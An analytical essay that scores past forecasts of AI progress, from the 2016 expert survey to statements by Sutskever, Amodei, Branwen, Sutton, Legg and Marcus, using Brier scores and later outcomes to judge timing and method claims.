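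Three of the tasks show how the calculation works. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that within five and a half years a program could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Levermore judged that this had happened, so the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, the median chance was 50%, and Levermore judged that it had not happened, which gives (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. For transcribing accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person, respondents gave 10% within five years and 50% within ten. Levermore rounded down to the last probability already reached, 10%, and judged that the task had been done, which gives (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The average of the three is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

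The score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. Levermore estimates that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and that ten (90% confidence interval 7 to 15) were. The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner. This suggests that the researchers had the general pace about right.

The first version of the analysis gave an average score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two rulings, deciding that AI had not met the task of beating the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen, but could explain its own play in games. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task was met, so the second change accounts for the whole difference. Changing one ruling on a task with a 10% forecast moves the average by 0.025, so just two such changes would account for the gap between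 0.21 and 0.26.

In Levermore's table, six tasks that AI had achieved, among them writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions, had forecasts of only 10% after rounding. These six tasks account for about 71% of the researchers' total squared error. Part of this error is unfair to the researchers, as Levermore acknowledges, because someone who gives 10% for year three and 50% for year ten presumably means something like 25% for year five and a half.

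It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is about 0.27. Someone who knew only how many tasks were likely, nine of the 32, and gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers.

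Levermore also cautions that the count of ten may be too low, because laboratories may have done some of the tasks without telling anyone, or may have been able to do them but never tried. Levermore adds that many of the rulings are subjective, and that skill at forecasting a few years ahead may not carry over to forecasts of several decades.

### The same tasks in December 2026

Half of the respondents instead gave probabilities for fixed dates, the earliest ten years away. The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, and AI Impacts published the medians for all 32 tasks, so they can now be scored without rounding.

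A cautious update keeps Levermore's rulings unless later evidence plainly overturns them. This raises the number of tasks counted as met from 10 to 13, because AI models can now write a school history essay that would earn high marks, translate between the major languages about as well as a fluent amateur, and match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

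The medians for ten years add up to 12.9 expected successes, so the researchers were almost exactly right about the number. Yet the Brier score is 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything. A few of the tasks show why:

| Task | Chance within ten years, as given in 2016 | Met by December 2026? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 90% | Not shown | 0.81 |
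| Beat the best StarCraft players from video of the screen | 70% | Not shown | 0.49 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical person | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 55% | Not shown | 0.30 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
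| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
| Routinely produce and prove publishable theorems | 5% | Not on the exact wording | 0.00 |

The researchers overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in writing and mathematics. Levermore had noticed much the same pattern in 2023, when text generation and coding were ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics were behind them. The errors cancelled out in the count because they were in opposite directions, but they did not cancel out in the score.

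Some of the rulings are open to challenge. A scorer could well decide that AI can now run a telephone banking service, read aloud like a voice actor, and produce a convincing new song in the style of Taylor Swift. The forecasts for these were 40%, 50% and 60%, so counting all three as met would raise the total to 16 but leave the score unchanged. The rulings on games affect the score more. A leading laboratory could almost certainly build a strong Angry Birds player, and respondents were told to ignore whether laboratories would choose to do so. Counting Angry Birds and StarCraft as feasible would improve the score to 0.21. Counting the theorems as well would bring it back to 0.24.

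The form of the question again affects the results. For the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Levermore's rounding produces 18 expected successes at ten years and a score of 0.30 on the same 13 rulings. So one half of the sample looks well calibrated and the other half too optimistic, although the organisers split a single population at random.

### How a good score can hide an error of decades

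The two mathematical tasks were among the most distant in the survey. In Grace and colleagues' own table, the median is 33.8 years for the Putnam competition and 43.4 years for research mathematics, which put them at about 2050 and 2059. (These medians come from the averaged curves, which is why they differ a little from the unprocessed answers of 35 and 50 years.)

The Putnam forecast was too late by roughly 24 years. In November 2025, a little over nine years after the survey, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

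The second task is harder to score because its wording was demanding. A system had to come up with theorems fit for top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". AI has since resolved several famous open problems, with proofs more than difficult enough to qualify, but people posed those problems and in some cases directed the work. The task as worded may therefore still be unmet. If it only requires AI to prove results of that standard, the forecast was off by about 33 years. Either way, the researchers' probability of 5% within ten years now looks much too low.

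None of this was visible in 2023, when Levermore scored both tasks as 10% forecasts of events that had not happened. Each contributed an error of only 0.01, as low as any on the list. The Putnam forecast failed less than three years later.

The reason is that a score taken early can barely tell one distant date from another. Suppose that one forecaster expects a task in 20 years and another in 80, and that for each of them the chance is the same every year. If the median is m years, the probability that the task is done within t years is

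P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

The first forecaster gives a 17% probability that the task will be done within five and a half years, and the second gives 5%. If the task is still undone at that point, their squared errors are 0.030 and 0.002. The difference nearly disappears when these errors are averaged with those for 31 other tasks. What remains favours the second forecaster, who said 80 years, even if the task is later done in year ten.

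The median respondent gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years. It has not arrived, so the squared error is 0.0001. Someone who expected HLMI in 2050 would score nearly the same as someone who thought it impossible. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found similarly little separation in more recent forecasts. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on questions about 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

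### Other numbers from the same years

Martin Ford's interviews for *Architects of Intelligence* provide a smaller sample of more prominent people. Of the 23 people he interviewed, Kurzweil and Brooks gave a year on the record and 16 others gave one anonymously. The average of the 18 answers was 2099, almost four decades later than the 2016 survey's figure for HLMI, so the more prominent people evidently did not give earlier dates. Because 16 of the answers are anonymous, nobody can match them to what the same people said about deep learning.

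In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly take over, a question that avoids the idea of human-level AI. The median answer was 22% with existing technology, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents saw an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. The 99% date, about 2068, is some 70 years earlier than the date for full automation forecast in 2016, though 99% of tasks is slightly short of full automation. The 40% forecast was for 2023, but it can't be scored without an agreed way to count tasks, and automation of a task may take years to appear in statistics after it becomes feasible.

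Forecasts with clearer terms tended to cover less time. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, publicly scored his own forecasts for 2016 and 2017. Such checking is rare and admirable, but forecasts about the coming year, such as those of Atari scores, test how closely someone follows the field rather than whether they know where it will end up. In 2019, people commissioned AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where questions carry written resolution criteria. By 2026, neither record could test a person's belief about AGI unless that person had expected AGI by then.

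### How the expected date has moved

Later surveys show whether the researchers' expectations changed as language models improved. The table compares these surveys with an earlier poll and a recent panel, and lists the event each group was asked about.

| Source | Asked in | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
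| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Machines do every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its definition was easier to meet than HLMI, and its sample was unusual. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, whose attendees may be predisposed to expect AGI early, and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The apparent move from the 2040s to 2061 therefore does not show that researchers became more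 pessimistic just as deep learning took off.

Asking the same people twice is a better test. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a late-2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is only that three years of progress, including AlphaGo Zero and the first large transformers such as GPT-2, had not visibly made their HLMI forecast earlier. Their forecasts for several near-term tasks did become earlier.

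The forecast hardly changed after the publication of GPT-3 either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the date as 2060 in the summer 2022 survey, one year earlier than in 2016. Grace (2022), in a preliminary report on the same survey, described the forecast as eight years shorter because researchers now expected to wait 37 years instead of 45, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by October 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the wider sample probably does not explain the shift.

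Even then, the answers were inconsistent. Of 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while HLMI had an earlier one. The date for full automation, which the later paper gives as 2136 in the 2016 survey, moved to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. That was still 69 years after the date for HLMI, though both forecasts came from people drawn from the same pool, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The researchers also still placed proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem among the most distant of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list, but AI agents resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems within three years.

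AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The title of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates have not moved later. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* on the method, she defends collecting them on the grounds that policy has to rest on somebody's guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than unstated ones.

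The most recent expert figure comes from a different population. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050, conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the year by which the chance reaches 50% falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is later than the 2047 estimate from the 2023 survey, even though the definition excludes physical work, but the difference does not by itself show that experts have pushed back their forecasts,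 because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

The same panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Dates without methods

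These surveys can be used to score timing, but we can learn almost nothing from a respondent's date for HLMI about whether they thought deep learning would be enough. Forecasts for narrow tasks have the same limitation. A respondent who expected an explicit theorem prover to win the Putnam would now get full marks for a correct date even if a language model won it.

The 2016 survey came closest to the question of method when it asked what had driven progress over the previous decade. Between 59 and 71 people answered each part. The median respondent thought progress would have been 50% lower if algorithms had advanced at half the rate, and also 50% lower if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. Halving the effort on training data would have reduced progress by 40%, and halving the number of researchers by 30%. The typical respondent therefore rated ideas and hardware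 about equally, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computing power is nearly all that matters or the view that it hardly matters. But the question was about the past, and advances in algorithms could include both better ways to train neural networks and replacements for them. Only forecasters who wrote down their reasons can provide evidence of which they had in mind.

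## Scoring those who expected larger neural networks to succeed

Many of the strongest believers in large neural networks worked at OpenAI, and before 2020 they published little about how far they expected the method to go. Their private emails and later interviews show some of what they thought. They saw earlier than almost anyone that much larger networks would keep improving. But the dates they predicted were far too early, and the most complete plan in their papers was to develop general intelligence through games and simulated worlds, with text playing a minor role.

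### What Sutskever wrote in private

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI after working with Hinton on the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. His emails from the company's early years came out in 2024, some through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others in posts by the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The most useful ones appeared in a post in which OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI therefore had a reason to choose emails about the cost of computing, but not to favor good forecasts, and it printed many bad ones.

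In a February 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said slow computers might also be an obstacle, but he could not tell. He thought large clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than talented people. He listed learning from unlabelled data, carrying knowledge from one task to another, and learning over a lifetime among the unsolved problems, and he thought the field was doing "pretty badly with language". Four years later, GPT-3 had made great progress on unlabelled data and on transfer between tasks, mostly because it was bigger. Anyone who read only this email would count Sutskever among those who thought AGI needed major new ideas.

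By the summer of 2017 his emphasis had changed. In June he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Large clusters had once let laboratories run many small experiments at once, he argued, but this helped so little that universities could still compete with Google. Now, he wrote, hundreds of chips could run a single experiment that was a hundred times bigger. In July he added that neural networks had been "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware.

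Yet he thought that several key ideas were missing, such as how to build a curious system, or one that applies familiar concepts in an unfamiliar situation. He believed hardware would help people find them, because breakthroughs had come from networks that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep it all in their heads, and if it takes less, they use a bigger network. Faster machines therefore let people test a wider range of ideas in ten days, and he expected that range to include the right algorithm.

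This is weaker than the claim that known methods would be enough if scaled up. In July 2017 Sutskever was also proposing to search for algorithms, which blurs the contrast Branwen drew in *The Scaling Hypothesis* between OpenAI, which bet on size, and DeepMind, which used computing power to search for the right algorithms.

The two emails from 2017 contain an unusual number of dated forecasts:

| Forecast | Due | Result |
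|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | A month late |
| It completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Missed |
| Its robotic hand manages a feat such as solving a Rubik's cube | December 2017 | Almost two years late |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a theorem that has long resisted proof | July 2020 | Missed by neural networks |
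| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed |
| Convincing chatbots exist | July 2020 | Arguable |
| No chatbot passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Right |
| Deep learning hardware becomes ten times faster every year | 2021–2022 | Missed |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2023–2025, on the fastest schedule | Missed on that schedule |

Sutskever gave no probabilities, but he wrote that the achievements due in 2020 "should" happen. If "should" means 80%, and the chatbots of early 2020 count as convincing, the Brier score for those four achievements is (3 × 0.64 + 0.04)/4 = 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50% to everything. If the chatbots do not count, the score is 0.64.

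A Brier score ignores how late an event was, though, and his dates were closer than most. Neural networks have since settled conjectures much older than his email, so he was about six years too early on theorems. The typical respondent to the 2016 survey was roughly 33 years too late, ignoring the survey's requirement that the machine also come up with the theorems. In September 2025, five years after his deadline, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest.

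The last forecast in the table is the hardest to judge. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. The words "in as little as" mean the forecast could still be right if the computing power took longer than four years to arrive, but hardware did not improve at the rate he assumed. He also believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. That could still prove true, although several companies have now spent more than that without building it.

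### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while he was at OpenAI. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said he had still not made it public and had shown it to only a few people. He was inspired partly by Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept early work on the nuclear chain reaction secret.

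As Amodei described it then, the memo named seven factors that decide whether a network succeeds. The core ones were the size of the network, the amount of computing power, the quantity and quality of the data, and a training objective rich enough to be worth pursuing. Two others were "symmetries", meaning that a network's design should suit the structure of its data, and "conditioning", meaning numerically stable training. He had forgotten the seventh. According to the memo, everything else mattered little, including most clever new methods. When Patel interviewed him again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he left out symmetries and included the length of training.

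The date is uncertain too. In 2026 Amodei placed the hypothesis in 2017, but he also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make the date June 2018 or later. He told Patel that when he first saw scaling work in 2019 he put the odds at "50/50", and he told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that his group had been among the first to recognise it in 2019 and 2020. These accounts are consistent if he had a hunch in 2017 and measurements two years later, but a hunch and a measured trend should receive different amounts of credit. The interviews themselves should not be scored, because they are recollections given after the outcome.

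If the memo matches Amodei's description, it would be the clearest early statement of the scale claim, and a correct one on the lenient ruling. It would also be hard to refute, because he can count new architectures and new objectives as parts of the original hypothesis. Patel asked whether talk of a blob of compute understated the importance of the transformer, given that older designs would not have produced the models of 2023. Amodei replied that the older networks had blocked the flow of information from the distant past, and that the transformer removed the blockage. Almost any invention can be redescribed in this way. When Patel asked how he would explain a halt in progress, Amodei said that something must be wrong with predicting the next word as an objective, and the objective is another of the seven factors.

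### Expecting success and betting on it

A laboratory can back an idea without expecting it to work. If success would be worth V, the attempt costs C, and the chance of success is p, then the attempt is worthwhile whenever

pV > C.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. Someone who valued success at more than $500 million should have been willing to pay that for a 1% chance of it. We can therefore infer little from OpenAI's decision to build the model about how likely its staff thought it was to succeed. Paul Christiano's 2016 case for planning around prosaic AGI likewise required only a serious possibility that it would come.

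Amodei's remembered odds of 50% fall in between. A 50% forecast shows no skill on its own, but it looks much better beside the alternatives. When the event happened, a 50% forecast would score 0.25, while a 5% forecast would score a worse 0.90. Amodei made a similar comparison himself, describing his claim as the view that success was much more likely than anyone thought. He did not say exactly what the 50% referred to.

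### OpenAI's analysis of computing power

This group's main public document before GPT-2 is a 2018 OpenAI study by Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the computation used to train well-known systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records the study's original claim that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. OpenAI later revised the figure to 3.4 months.

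OpenAI had reasons to think this could continue for several more years. New companies were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine several ways of spreading one job over many machines. The largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. The company also observed that in many areas, more computing power seemed to improve results predictably.

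The growth slowed almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice the 1,860 that AlphaGo Zero had used 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the total by about 550 over that period.

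AlphaGo was part of the problem. Epoch AI treats the two largest AlphaGo systems as outliers because most of their computation went into playing practice games, and finds that including them distorts the whole trend. Without them, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, doubling roughly every six months. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, also concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figures overstated the pace by a factor of about two. If computation had grown tenfold a year after GPT-3, the training run for GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have used about ten times as much as Epoch AI estimates it did.

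OpenAI warned only against being sure that the growth would soon stop. No outcome could have refuted that, so it did not strictly make a false prediction. Readers who took the curve as a forecast were badly wrong. Sutskever, who expected hardware to improve tenfold a year, was further off, because the 4.2-fold figure includes larger budgets as well as better chips.

This failure did not weaken the case for scaling. GPT-3 used only twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero but about 41,000 times as much as the original transformer. Language models had started far behind the largest systems, so they could grow very quickly until they caught up, which Epoch AI dates to around mid-2020. The record for the largest training run grew little for three years, while the most important change, the growth of language models, took place well below that record.

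### Games or text

Sutskever explained in his emails why games looked promising. In self-play, a program competes against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and the task never becomes too easy. The rules can be simple while the best strategy is very complex, and no one has to collect data. In June 2017 he called self-play "a key path to AGI", and a month later he expected researchers to find the right algorithm in "a competitive multiagent simulation". He mentioned language mainly as something that simulated agents might invent among themselves.

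Amodei was less committed to games. He told Patel that he had seen networks do better in speech recognition, Dota and robotics when they were larger and trained for longer on more data. He already thought that a network could learn a great deal from predicting words, because predicting the words of a story may require it to work out what a character who has left the room believes. GPT-1 convinced him, because a network that could predict text needed only a little further training to do other language tasks. But his memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular".

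Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses numbers to illustrate the argument for text. A network's error can be measured in bits per character, and random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. A network that always matches "she" to a woman's name instead of guessing lowers its error by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. People's error is about 0.7 bits. The last small improvements therefore require knowledge of the world and reasoning, and a network that keeps reducing its error will eventually have to acquire both.

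That argument shows what a nearly perfect predictor would have to know, but not that anyone could train one. There might not be enough text in the world, the network might use up its capacity memorising facts, or its design might be unable to represent abstract ideas. Branwen had found the argument unconvincing for these reasons, and changed position only when GPT-3 worked. So in 2017 nobody could have confidently forecast LLMs by reasoning alone, and Sutskever's preference for games was not foolish when AlphaGo was the best evidence available.

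Reinforcement learning did return, and Amodei told Patel in 2026 that performance was improving with training on rewarded tasks as smoothly as it had with training on text. However, he had misjudged the order, which he counts among the things he did not foresee. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 had learned so much about language that adding rewards might be more efficient than further scaling. Sutskever deserves partial credit for insisting on reinforcement learning, but none for the simulated worlds full of competing agents.

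*The Scaling Hypothesis* is valuable evidence of who was surprised because Branwen wrote it within months of GPT-3, before opinion had settled. It also made a serious error, predicting that few organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) that many researchers had scoffed at the paper when it appeared, and that within half a year others were explaining that they had predicted it all along. This is one hostile observer's account, but it describes hindsight bias.

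The 2022 essay also made new forecasts, and its author later added verdicts in brackets. The author judged the forecast that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data "largely true". The author called the forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models "the most important wrong prediction", since ChatGPT came out six months later and its rivals rushed to follow. Grading one's own forecasts is less reliable than having an outsider do it, but the author deserves credit for leaving the worst error on the page.

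### Sutton's essay and Legg's date

Rich Sutton does not accept LLMs as confirmation of *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), though the essay is often cited as having predicted them. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that an LLM learns to imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent pursues goals and learns from the consequences of its actions. Patel later paraphrased the objection to Amodei, warning that Sutton might not put it that way. In Patel's version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, or a specially built practice environment to learn how to use a spreadsheet, and the fact that LLMs do need them suggests that researchers are scaling the wrong thing.

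Amodei answered that the practice environments serve the same purpose as varied text. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary writing and did not generalise well, while GPT-2 was trained on pages from all over the web and did. He expects training on a wide enough range of rewarded tasks to have the same effect. He conceded that people learn from far fewer words than models do and that he cannot fully explain why. His best guess is that training partly takes the place of evolution, which gave people brains that are not random at birth. That may explain the difference, but it does not meet Sutton's demand for a machine that keeps learning from its own experience.

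The essay should be scored on its words, regardless of Sutton's later dislike of LLMs. LLMs did beat language systems full of hand-written rules, as the essay's case for general methods implied. But Sutton also wrote that AI should be able to discover things as people do instead of containing what people have already discovered, and a network trained on human text contains a great deal of that. His later objection to LLMs therefore has a real basis in the essay. The fairest ruling is a hit for the general lesson and no score on LLMs, which the essay did not predict.

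Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is known for a date. In a blog post at the end of 2011 he described his forecast for human-level AGI as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. For such a curve,

median = mean^(2/3) × mode^(1/3),

with each measured in years from the time of the forecast. Taking the middle of each year gives 16.5^(2/3) × 13.5^(1/3) ≈ 15.4 years, or about the middle of 2027. The same curve gives AGI a chance of roughly 47% by the end of 2026. Its absence so far costs him a squared error of about 0.22, hardly better than a coin toss, but the forecast is still open, and AGI in 2029 would make it look excellent beside the 2061 of the 2016 survey. Legg was still giving 2028 as the even-odds year in 2023. Strictly, neither statement falls between 2016 and 2019.

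### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The technical part of this prediction held up fairly well on narrow tasks. In January 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported that a network had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But the five-year forecast failed for the profession as a whole. Radiologists also consult other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for their conclusions. Hinton's advice was worse than his forecast, since an American doctor who ignored it and started specialist training in 2016 finished around 2021 in a profession that was still hiring. In 2017 Hinton said that researchers should throw away backpropagation and start again. Evidently someone can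 overestimate what deep learning will do in a hospital and still doubt that it leads to AGI.

Predicted dates for driverless cars failed more often. In October 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020. John Zimmer, Lyft's president, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides by 2021. None of this happened on time. Even rare errors matter in driving, because a car that handles 99.9% of miles safely still fails once every thousand miles. Because of this problem, Gwern predicted in May 2022 that driverless cars would make no major progress for two years. By May 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week, so that forecast was probably too pessimistic.

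These failures should lower the optimists' scores on timing, but not on whether deep learning is sufficient for AGI, since self-driving cars can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the method. Everyone who made these promises assumed that systems that did impressively well on ordinary cases would soon work reliably on all of them. Sutskever assumed the same when he forecast that robotics would be solved by 2020.

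### The scores, and the problem of picking winners

The table gives the verdicts on the five claims. OpenAI's analysis of computing power has no row because it contains none of these claims.

| Statement | How specific | Ingredient | No stall | Scale | Sufficiency | AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, February 2016 | Names missing abilities, no dates | Not made | Not made | Denied; wrong on the lenient ruling | Doubted; leaning wrong on the lenient ruling | None |
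| Sutskever, July 2017 | Many dates, no probabilities | Leaning right | Right so far | Not made | Unclear | Wrong on its fastest schedule |
| Amodei's memo, as he recalls it (provisional) | Seven factors, no dates | Leaning right | Not made | Right on the lenient ruling | Leaning right on the lenient ruling | None |
| Sutton, 2019 | General, no dates | Not made | Not made | Right as a general lesson | Not made | None |
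| Legg, 2011 | A full probability distribution | Not made | Not made | Not made | Not made | Open |

These people may be on the list only because they won. If twenty groups had each backed a different approach with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even if none had special insight. Supporters of architecture search, in which computers test thousands of network designs, shared the faith in computation but lost, and they are not now celebrated as visionaries. OpenAI had named the method as one way to use more computing power. Four years later Gwern, who had been keen on the idea, called that work a waste compared with simply enlarging a standard network.

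Scoring every forecast in a document, instead of only the most famous one, reduces this bias. Only one of Sutskever's ten dated forecasts from 2017 is a clear success, and that was a forecast that something would not happen. Amodei is also modest about his record. He told Patel that he had been "wrong about most things" and that being right about a tenth of them was enough to stand out.

The objection is weaker when predictions are scored on their reasons rather than their outcomes, because a lucky guesser who names the winning method is less likely to explain in advance why it will win. In June 2017 Sutskever argued that the size of a single experiment had begun to matter more than the number of experiments, and that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. OpenAI says it realised in the same period that AGI would take billions of dollars a year.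 It acted on this reasoning in March 2019, more than a year before GPT-3 came out, by creating a profit-making arm that could raise such sums.

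## Scoring those who expected deep learning to fall short

Critics of deep learning are easier to score than its supporters because they published their arguments and usually explained what they thought was missing. Gary Marcus was the most systematic. His January 2018 paper lists ten limits of deep learning and concludes that AGI will need other techniques as well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave dates with his skeptical predictions, and several others made at least one claim specific enough to check.

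### Marcus's ten limits

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's paper include the words "thus far". They describe the deep learning of 2018, mostly accurately, and later systems can't make those descriptions false. They count as predictions only because Marcus went on to argue that AGI would need "different kinds of solutions". The table therefore records whether each limit remained as deep learning grew.

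| Limit | What would have counted against it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Learning a new concept from a definition or a few examples | Reduced |
| Learns shallowly and transfers little | Success on unfamiliar tasks without retraining | Reduced |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Human-level handling of nested clauses and new combinations of familiar parts | Overcome |
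| Struggles with open-ended inference | Human-level accuracy on questions whose answers a text only implies | Overcome |
| Is not transparent enough | A dependable way to trace why a network gave an answer | Still true |
| Does not integrate prior knowledge well | Right answers to common-sense questions without special training | Overcome |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Nothing definite, because of the word "inherently" | Never testable |
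| Presumes a stable world | Good performance after the world changes | Reduced |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Consistent success, even on inputs meant to fool it | Still true |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Guarantees about behaviour in new circumstances | Still true |

Marcus was most clearly wrong about common sense. He listed questions that people answer without any training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He thought deep learning had "little to offer such problems" and knew of nobody who had tried to solve them with it. He also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that "no training set will tell us that". Chatbots now answer all of these questions easily after training on a large part of the web.

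Language models also improved at open-ended inference. Marcus's example was telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" and inferring who is leaving whom. The Winograd schemas, on which GPT-2 scored 70.7%, test a similar ability. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Marcus and four co-authors reported that language models had passed 90% by 2019, though they did not accept this as proof of common sense.

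Marcus's evidence about hierarchy came from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found in 2017 that such networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar instructions in new ways. But Marcus did not mention the transformer, which had appeared seven months before his paper and had already done well at grammatical parsing. Later models based on the transformer can handle clauses inside clauses and write deeply nested computer programs.

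Marcus illustrated deep learning's data limit with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word as soon as they hear the definition, but he said deep learning had no mechanism for learning this way. Two years later GPT-3 could do it, and its makers tested it on made-up words. But GPT-3 first had to train on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, so the limit has been reduced but not overcome.

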